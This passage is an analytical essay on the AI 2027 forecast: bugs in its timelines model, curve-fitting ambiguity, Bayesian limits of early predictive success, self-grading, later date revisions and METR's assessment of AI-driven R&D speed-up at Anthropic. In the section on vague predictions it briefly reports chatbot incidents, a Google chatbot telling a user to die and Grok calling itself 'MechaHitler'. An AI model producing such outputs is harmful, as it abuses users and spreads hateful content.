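The cause was a bug in the code. In the model, AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's estimate, 8.5 at the end. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two factors, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives about 1.9. Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later.

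It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past results much better. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication, and argued that the fit shouldn't count for much because the measurements were few and noisy. That seems right, and it means that the good fit is hardly evidence for the curve, just as a poor fit would hardly have been evidence against it.

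The second method depended even less on its data. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI systems would reach the target in 2026. But the simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had picked, which in Lifland's case ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also needed a guess about the highest possible score. When titotal let a computer choose that as well, the curve levelled off near the current scores and never reached the target, a result titotal didn't believe either.

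The AI Futures Project defended choosing the dates by judgement because Lifland thought the fitted curve allowed for too little uncertainty. It agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about this, and it dropped RE-Bench from the model that replaced this one in December 2025.

### The graph on the website

*AI 2027* also showed a graph of a curve rising through METR's past results to the superhuman coder of March 2027. Titotal found that the forecasting model had not produced this curve. Lifland had intended a simpler one, with each doubling 15% quicker than the last, and had set it to reach that milestone at about the right time for the story. Kokotajlo and Alexander later posted versions of the graph that included newly released AI models and said the new results fitted the prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure.

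The AI Futures Project apologised and relabelled the graph. Lifland had planned to use a real run of the model but ran out of time. While preparing its reply, the team found that the formula behind the curve was also wrong. It argues that the mistake made its case look weaker, because the model's typical path to March 2027 was lower than the curve in 2025, and the new results would have been above that path. That may be true, but the team itself says such results are mainly evidence of how fast the time horizon is doubling, and much weaker evidence of whether the doublings are getting quicker.

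### Six curves through the same points

Near the end of the critique, titotal drew six curves and gave a reason someone might believe each one. Some of the reasons involve ignoring the oldest or newest results. Each curve's date is when it reaches the time horizon the two forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
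| Each doubling is 20% quicker than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at about 10 hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of them. In a separate comparison, a gently accelerating curve and a superexponential one with adjusted settings were almost indistinguishable on the past data, but by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other had reached infinity.

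The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on its own blog. So both sides agree that the past results are consistent with very different futures, but they disagree about how likely each one is.

If two curves make the past measurements equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so by Bayes' theorem the measurements don't favour either curve. Later measurements can distinguish the curves once their predictions diverge, but METR had only 11 data points when titotal was writing.

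### Whether the date or the model came first

Lifland wrote the first draft of the story in early 2024, about a year before METR published its time horizons, so the year 2027 can't have come from the first method. Kokotajlo has explained that they used his median at the time. He had based it on arguments about training AI models to carry out long tasks and on a very rough early version of the second method.

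The team then worked on the story and the appendices at the same time. They used some of the research directly in the plot, including the forecasts of computing power. The forecasts of dates had less influence, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the date forecasts were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the model had shown that 2027 was implausible. If so, the model was a check on a date they already had. It was a weak check, because the superexponential runs were bound to finish within a few years almost regardless of their starting point.

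The modelling did change the forecasters' minds, though. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, largely because of the modelling. Lifland's median for AI that is better than people at nearly everything had moved earlier, from the mid-2030s to about 2031. If they had only been justifying a conclusion they already held, their medians would probably have matched the year in their title.

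### A flawed model or an unstated guess

Titotal's strongest complaint was that some readers were basing life decisions on the model. A physicist expects a model to have either a solid theory behind it or a record of matching data before anyone uses it to make decisions, and titotal thought this one had neither.

The AI Futures Project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone might put a 10% chance on human-level AI arriving before she graduates and decide to go anyway. If she instead refuses to give a number because the question is too speculative, and goes, she has in effect assumed that human-level AI is a long way off. She has made a forecast either way, but other people can examine it only if she states the number.

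The model's later corrections support this defence. Because the code was public, titotal and Johnson could find mistakes in it, which they could not have done with an intuitive guess. The AI Futures Project paid them $500 each. Correcting all the problems they raised and a few smaller ones moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

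But this also shows that the original 55% deserved little weight. It fell by nearly half without any news about AI, because two outsiders working in their spare time noticed errors and omissions. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one earlier because he feared people would dismiss work he considered informative.

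Building an explicit model can serve a forecaster better than guessing, because she has to check that her beliefs are consistent. That doesn't mean readers should treat the model as evidence separate from her opinion. If Lifland chose the shape of the curve by judgement, the date it produces largely restates that judgement, which readers may already have counted as testimony.

### Changing one input at a time

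A reader can test any forecasting model for this problem if she can change its inputs. She picks an input, decides how far the forecast ought to move if that input were different, then changes it and compares the result. She needs to decide first because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. The test should cover both a measured input and an assumed one.

Here is the test on the simplified superexponential curve, which takes 29 months to complete ten doublings.

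| Change | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|
| The starting time horizon is half as long | 1.6 months longer |
| The starting time horizon is a millionth as long | 14 months longer |
| Each doubling is 5% quicker than the last, instead of 10% | 7 months longer |
| Each doubling is 20% quicker than the last | 9 months shorter |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 16 months longer |

Dropping the assumption that doublings get quicker changes the forecast more than a millionfold error in the starting point does. The measured doubling time has more influence than the starting point, since doubling it would double the wait. But Lifland and Jurkovic also had to choose the doubling time, from estimates that ranged from 2.5 to 7 months depending on the benchmark and the years included.

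One weakness of the test is that changing a single input can describe a situation that would never occur, as the AI Futures Project's advice about shifting the curve illustrates. If the forecast doesn't move, the reader should ask whether another input should have changed too, and whether the forecasters said so before anyone ran the test.

A model that gives nearly the same date whatever its data show provides almost no evidence for that date, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is no reason to think the forecast is false, since some outcomes barely depend on where they start. A cup of tea will be at room temperature in six hours whether it is at 80°C or 90°C now, and a model that ignored the difference would be a good one. We can trust that model because people have watched many cups of tea cool. Nobody has yet watched an AI model's time horizon go from months to centuries,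 so the superexponential curve has no such record, though it could still be right. A reader who had raised her estimate from 10% to 15% because of the model should go back to 10%, and would need another reason to go lower.

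## Whether early successes support a scenario's later claims

By the autumn of 2026, readers could compare the first year and a half of *AI 2027* with real events. If those early predictions were mostly accurate, should a reader who still gives superintelligence by 2030 a 10% chance take the story's ending more seriously?

Suppose a scenario has an early part with a 50% chance of coming true and an ending about superintelligence with a 10% chance, and the two are independent. The whole scenario has a 50% × 10% = 5% chance. If the early part comes true, the scenario's probability doubles to 10%, because only the ending remains uncertain. But the probability of the ending is still 10%, so the early success is not evidence about superintelligence.

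### Irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. It began with a simple account of evidence, in which an observation supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis logically implies it. Newton's theory of gravity implies that the moon raises tides, so the tides support the theory. But "Newton was right and the moon is hollow" implies the same tides, so on this account the tides support that hypothesis too.

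Bayes' theorem doesn't make the problem go away. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call an added claim X irrelevant if, given the hypothesis H, it makes no difference to the probability of the evidence E:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

They prove that if E supports H, it must also support "H and X". But unless X is certain given H, the combination gains fewer percentage points than H does alone:

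gain of (H and X) = P(X | H) × gain of H

In the example, the probability of the early part rose by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%. The ending has a 10% chance given the early part, so the probability of the whole scenario rose by 10% of that amount, or 5 points, from 5% to 10%.

Early successes can support a scenario as a whole without supporting its ending, so it is a mistake to assume that the ending gains support too. Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) sets out the principle behind this assumption, that evidence for a theory is also evidence for everything the theory implies. If that were right, the tides would be evidence that the moon is hollow, and evidence for anything would be evidence for everything. Fitelson rejects the principle.

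*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* objects that such solutions depend on how one measures support, and that they only soften the conflict with intuition. Hawthorne and Fitelson concede the first point. If support is the new probability divided by the old one, the early part and the whole scenario gained equal support, since both probabilities doubled. A forecaster does not need to settle this dispute, because the ending's probability is 10% whichever measure she uses.

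*Irrelevant conjunction* extends the problem to bad news. Suppose a disappointing test result cuts the probability of the early part from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points. The probability of the whole scenario then falls from 5% to 2%, a drop of only 3 points. Measured in points, a scenario with many unrelated claims attached seems to survive failures well only because it had so little probability to lose.

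### When both parts depend on the pace of progress

The parts of a real scenario are seldom independent. Hawthorne and Fitelson mention two coin tosses. Someone who knows the coin's chance of landing heads learns nothing about the second toss from the first, but someone who doesn't know it can learn a little. For example, if the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, heads on the first toss raises the chance of heads on the second from 75% to 83%.

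In an AI scenario, the pace of progress can have the same role as the coin's weighting. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance and thinks the scenario's early part and its ending are independent given the pace.

| | If progress is fast (30%) | If progress is slower (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early part happens | 90% | 33% | 50% |
| Ending happens | 30% | 1.4% | 10% |

In 1,000 such futures, the early part happens in 270 of the 300 fast ones and 231 of the 700 slower ones. Once she has seen it happen, the chance that progress is fast is 270 in 501, or 54%. The ending's probability becomes

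(54% × 30%) + (46% × 1.4%) ≈ 17%

If the early part had failed, the ending's probability would have dropped to about 3%. Early success can therefore support an ending, but in this example it does so only because it is evidence that progress is fast. Even if fast progress were certain, the ending would have only a 30% chance. Whether it happens also depends on questions that the early part doesn't test, such as how much research speeds up when AI systems take it over.

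The result depends heavily on the 33%. If slower progress would have produced the same early events 80% of the time, seeing them should raise her probability of the ending only to about 11%, compared with about 27% if it would have produced them 5% of the time. She has to consider how likely a correct prediction was in the futures she is trying to rule out before she can learn anything from it.

### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

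In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. When Scott Alexander launched *AI 2027*, he cited the story as a credential for Kokotajlo, the new scenario's lead author. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though he also listed some exceptions.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three chapters.

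| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own bottom row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which is an adding mistake.)

The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). This matters because a forecaster can score well by predicting the obvious. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was a figure for the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024. All seven of Kokotajlo's clear failures had a difficulty of at least 3. The share he got right fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, and *AI 2027* makes its most dramatic claims in its later chapters.

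An outside grader made this assessment in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition. It changed in several places after the grader showed it to Eli Lifland, who did not review every item.

Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of AI agents that check each other's work, which he called "bureaucracies". He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he dated them two years too late. He was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, and he expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. The 2025 grader likewise found the technical predictions better than the social ones.

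The two assessments disagree about Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 grader listed it among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. If two people can judge the same prediction so differently, a few points' difference in the total score means little.

Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of *AI 2027* seemed implausible to her, but that his record made her nervous. She asked how much that record should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. He thought *AI 2027* was an easier forecast because it looks fewer years ahead, but a harder one because it covers more technological changes. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

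Kokotajlo's 2021 story supports some chapters of *AI 2027* more than others. It ends before AI systems take over AI research, so it tested his understanding of how chatbots would become agents. Its success is a good reason to trust him about 2025 and 2026, but a weaker reason to trust him about an explosion of research in 2027. People also went back to grade the story partly because it was turning out well, while bad scenarios from 2021 have probably gone ungraded.

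### The authors grade their own scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 12 February 2026) compared the scenario's first chapters with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
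| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they concluded that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. According to a note added in July 2026, a preliminary look at newer data gives about 75%.

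The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, such as money and computing power, and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project explained in a footnote that the results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The team cared more about what AI models could do with that computing power, so it didn't want computing power to make up nearly half the score. That is a good reason, and it led to the less flattering figure. But the choice of average changed the score about as much as five more months of data did.

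The result also depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. The same measurements of METR's 80% time horizon were slightly ahead of a typical path from the forecasting model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 (a score of 1.04), but well behind the mistaken curve on the *AI 2027* website (0.66).

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A review on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important component, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo answered that the team had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that it had since been growing about as fast as predicted, but from a lower base. Lifland added that the figure is an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly.

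Their explanation corrects a natural misreading of the 17%, but it doesn't refute the reviewer's point. The ending of *AI 2027* depends on AI accelerating AI research, and hardly at all on OpenAI's valuation. From a lower base, AI also has further to go before it triples the pace of research. An average that gives money and research speed equal weight can look good even when research speed, which drives the plot, lags behind.

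Observer (2026) reported the result as progress "toward AGI" at about two-thirds of the expected pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. The two-thirds figure was an average over measures such as revenue, chips and test scores, and nobody had measured progress toward AGI itself.

### Stretching the calendar

Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the later dates by dividing the time from publication to each event by the pace. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, so an event in January 2027 moves to December 2027. Here is the same calculation for other averages.

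| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The authors adjusted these dates because they expected spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. This put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for fully automated coding at the time was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

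Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the observed pace of progress can delay the predicted takeoff but can't rule it out. Even a pace of 10% would only have put superintelligence in the 2050s. The method includes a step for checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but no average of revenue and test scores can show that. If AI gets steadily better at coding but research never takes off, the early measurements could look much the same as they would if the scenario were running a year late.

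### Predictions that nearly any future would meet

*AI 2027* describes a company that has a written specification of how its model should behave and trains the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The AI Futures Project marked this prediction as correct but admitted that it was "an easy one". It was already true at publication, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The prediction that agents would be unreliable in mid-2025 was nearly as easy. Marcus had accepted that chapter when the scenario came out, though he thought each later passage was less likely than the one before, so its coming true couldn't settle any disagreement between him and the authors.

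Even well-informed critics expect much of the story up to the end of 2026. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen were among those who spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They found none, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article the two groups wrote together for Asterisk. Both groups thought AI systems might soon master most existing tests but might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

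This doesn't make the early successes worthless, because some people expected AI progress to stall. Suppose the reader starts with three possible futures:

| Future | Before | Chance of the early chapters | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research takes off by 2030 | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| AI keeps improving as a normal technology | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| Progress stalls | 30% | 20% | 9% |

Both groups can correctly say that events have matched their expectations. A takeoff is a little more likely than before, but still one-sixth as likely as normal technology. One commenter at Second Thoughts made the same point, calling *AI 2027* "really two stories", an ordinary one until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and said that the first does not imply the second.

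Revenue was a more demanding prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Forecasters with excellent records on world events expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd estimates that overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, and he ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he compared because most of the others underestimated progress.

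This growth is evidence for fast progress, because many careful forecasters had thought it unlikely. But it is only indirect evidence about a takeoff, since companies could be paying for AI that helps their programmers and answers their customers even if that AI couldn't run a research project.

The speed-up of AI research would be better evidence for telling the scenario apart from a world of normal technology. In *AI 2027*, AI makes progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which seems less likely to happen so soon if AI is a normal technology. But the speed-up is also the hardest figure to measure. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before AI can do everything people can, but warned on Second Thoughts that there may be no "obvious smoking guns".

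### Vague predictions and missing rivals

Several predictions without numbers are hard to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project called this a "potential counterexample" because it was partly provoked, and a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke. The project also noted that companies now update their models frequently. A reader replied that nobody had defined "frequently", and that the story had led him to expect daily or weekly retraining.

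People who grade their own predictions tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour, even if they try not to. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this risk by publishing a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction, and their headline figure was not especially flattering to them. But they chose the categories, estimated the research speed-up themselves and decided when the "spirit" of a prediction was correct.

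Outside graders have their own limits. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the story "roughly one month behind". A month's delay on a five-month forecast is a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than that phrase suggests, and even a sceptic would hardly have expected a much larger error so soon. The paper also called these the easiest predictions to verify. The *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 predictions and invites readers to dispute its marks, which is good practice, but it isn't neutral, because its author hopes it will create a sense of urgency.

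A larger difficulty is that there is no rival scenario whose score could be compared with that of *AI 2027*. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* contained no serious analysis of alternatives. Kokotajlo wanted his critics to offer an alternative, and on the Limitless Podcast he asked Narayanan to describe the future he expected and say where it would first diverge from *AI 2027*. Narayanan answered that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025, with the differences building up over decades. That is a real prediction, but it would need much more detail to be graded month by month.

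The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts, among other things, that AI won't outperform most AI researchers or programmers by the end of 2027, and that by July 2027 nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a month. One of the *AI 2027* authors replied under it that he agreed with most of the list in his median case. If the sceptic is right, the *AI 2027* scenario will have failed, but that author's own forecast may have done quite well.

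Suppose somebody did write a rival scenario with 20 dated predictions on the same subjects as *AI 2027*. On 15 of them the two agree, and each gives the same chance of success. On the other five, *AI 2027* gives the event a 70% chance and the rival gives it 30%. If three of the five events happen, and they are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.7³ × 0.3²) / (0.3³ × 0.7²) = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3

in favour of *AI 2027*. If only two happen, it is 2.3 in favour of the rival. The 15 shared predictions make no difference to the comparison, even if every one of them comes true. The two groups who wrote the Asterisk essay said they were working together on measures that would tell their futures apart in advance.

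## How forecasters revised their dates when information arrived, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made four main revisions to its forecast dates between December 2025 and November 2026. The first moved the dates later, and the other three moved them earlier.

The team revised its dates partly because of measurements of AI systems and testimony from people who build them, and partly because it changed its own forecasting model and its judgement about the model's inputs. Changing a model can improve a forecast, but it adds no new information about AI, and it means the old date was already a poor reading of the evidence.

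Most of the dates are for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Changed modelling |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Measurement and changed judgement |
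| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Changed modelling |

In December 2025 the team replaced the timelines model that titotal had criticised. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The team attributed most of the delay to its modelling, because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before then. The later date therefore did not show that AI progress had slowed by three years.

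### April 2026

In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, reversing most of the previous delay. Three of its four main reasons concern METR's time horizons. In January METR had released a new version of its tests, with longer tasks added and flawed ones removed. *METR Time Horizons* explains that earlier signs of growth faster than METR's seven-month doubling had rested on only six data points. The new version showed faster growth, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued it. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

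Their fourth reason was a change of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The shorter target requires about 1.6 fewer doublings. At four months per doubling, that saves about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his median, and less if each doubling is quicker than the last. The team reports no such cut for Lifland, whose median moved about as far, so the measurements may have been enough to cause a change of that size.

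Opus 4.6's test results supported the faster trend in Kokotajlo's forecast, and the model also impressed him enough that he lowered the target. Using the model both ways is reasonable if he was impressed by something the time horizon doesn't measure, such as how well the model handles messy work. Otherwise he counted the same evidence twice. The team also pointed out that this milestone in *AI 2027* would arrive in 2028 if events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, but the 65% is an average that already included METR's measurements.

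Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered the views of researchers at AI companies whom they respect, who kept saying that automated AI research would arrive sooner than the team expected. The team gave this little weight because many other researchers expect it later, but argued that it was still some evidence. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so by conservation of expected evidence, the fact that some did must be at least a slight reason to believe it.

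### August 2026

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or how strongly the trend will accelerate. They added two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

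Their simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other rows below change one input at a time.

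| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The old superexponential curve barely changed when its starting point was wrong by a factor of a million, but here the date moves by more than two and a half years across the range of uplift figures Kokotajlo had considered. This is an improvement, but it makes the forecast only as good as the measurement of uplift, which was poor.

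The figure of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic employees, and people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

The 1.04 comes from a METR experiment that probably underestimated how much AI helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of the tasks without AI. Losing the people who relied on AI most would make it look less useful than it was. Those who remained sometimes ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Kokotajlo didn't fully trust these measurements,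 so he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and used his judgement to settle on 2, after also considering other researchers' estimates.

Although revenue is easier to measure, it is harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have grown faster each year as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company had sped up.

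The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method only sets how much progress an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model is the same for all three.

### METR's report on Anthropic

In the autumn, outsiders got a closer look at how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports on an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on how it trains its models, how much computing power it uses, and how its unreleased models score on tests. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted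 access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff came to this view, though they disagreed on some points and remained very uncertain.

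The main measurement behind it uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The method estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, so a model doesn't have to take every test to get a score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first.

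For Anthropic's models, the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. But Lorica reports that other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

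Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered for the lower figure. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's scores may understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the earlier rate was actually 13 points a year, the ratio would be about 1.5.

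METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR estimated the 1.9 from test scores, but the 80% is its overall judgement, which it called substantially uncertain.

All of this concerns tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

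The report's most startling number comes from informal polls on the company's Slack and deserves the least weight. Employees using the most capable unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the whole company's speed. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

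METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this finding.

### Sceptical readings

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that the acceleration is good evidence about AI in general. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of it was Anthropic catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than moving ahead of them. The figure of 1.4 for models from all companies fits this explanation, but it also fits the two that METR considered.

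He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. But if those inputs caused most of the acceleration, 80% is too high a share to attribute to AI. Their analysis is a reason to doubt that figure, though it leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

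Naam mainly argues that AI does much worse in real research than on tests. Internal data suggest that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

These short tasks are compatible with METR's finding, because a researcher can work much faster with an assistant that handles ten-minute jobs. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was helping them do research, not doing most of it alone. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the trend will soon produce AI that needs no human researchers, because such AI would have to complete long, messy projects reliably. However, the figures come from other companies, and Anthropic has not published comparable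 ones.

### From METR's estimate to a new date

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first converted METR's estimate into a quantity that their model predicts, how much AI speeds up AI progress, and got 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to the old rate of 1 makes 1.7.

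They concluded that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7-fold speedup can't be compared directly with the scenario's 1.9-fold speedup by the end of 2026, because the first covers all AI progress, some of which comes from more computing power, and the second covers only software. If, for illustration, software accounts for half of all progress and the other half is unaffected, software has to advance 2.4 times as fast, more than the scenario's 1.9, for the total to advance 1.7 times as fast.

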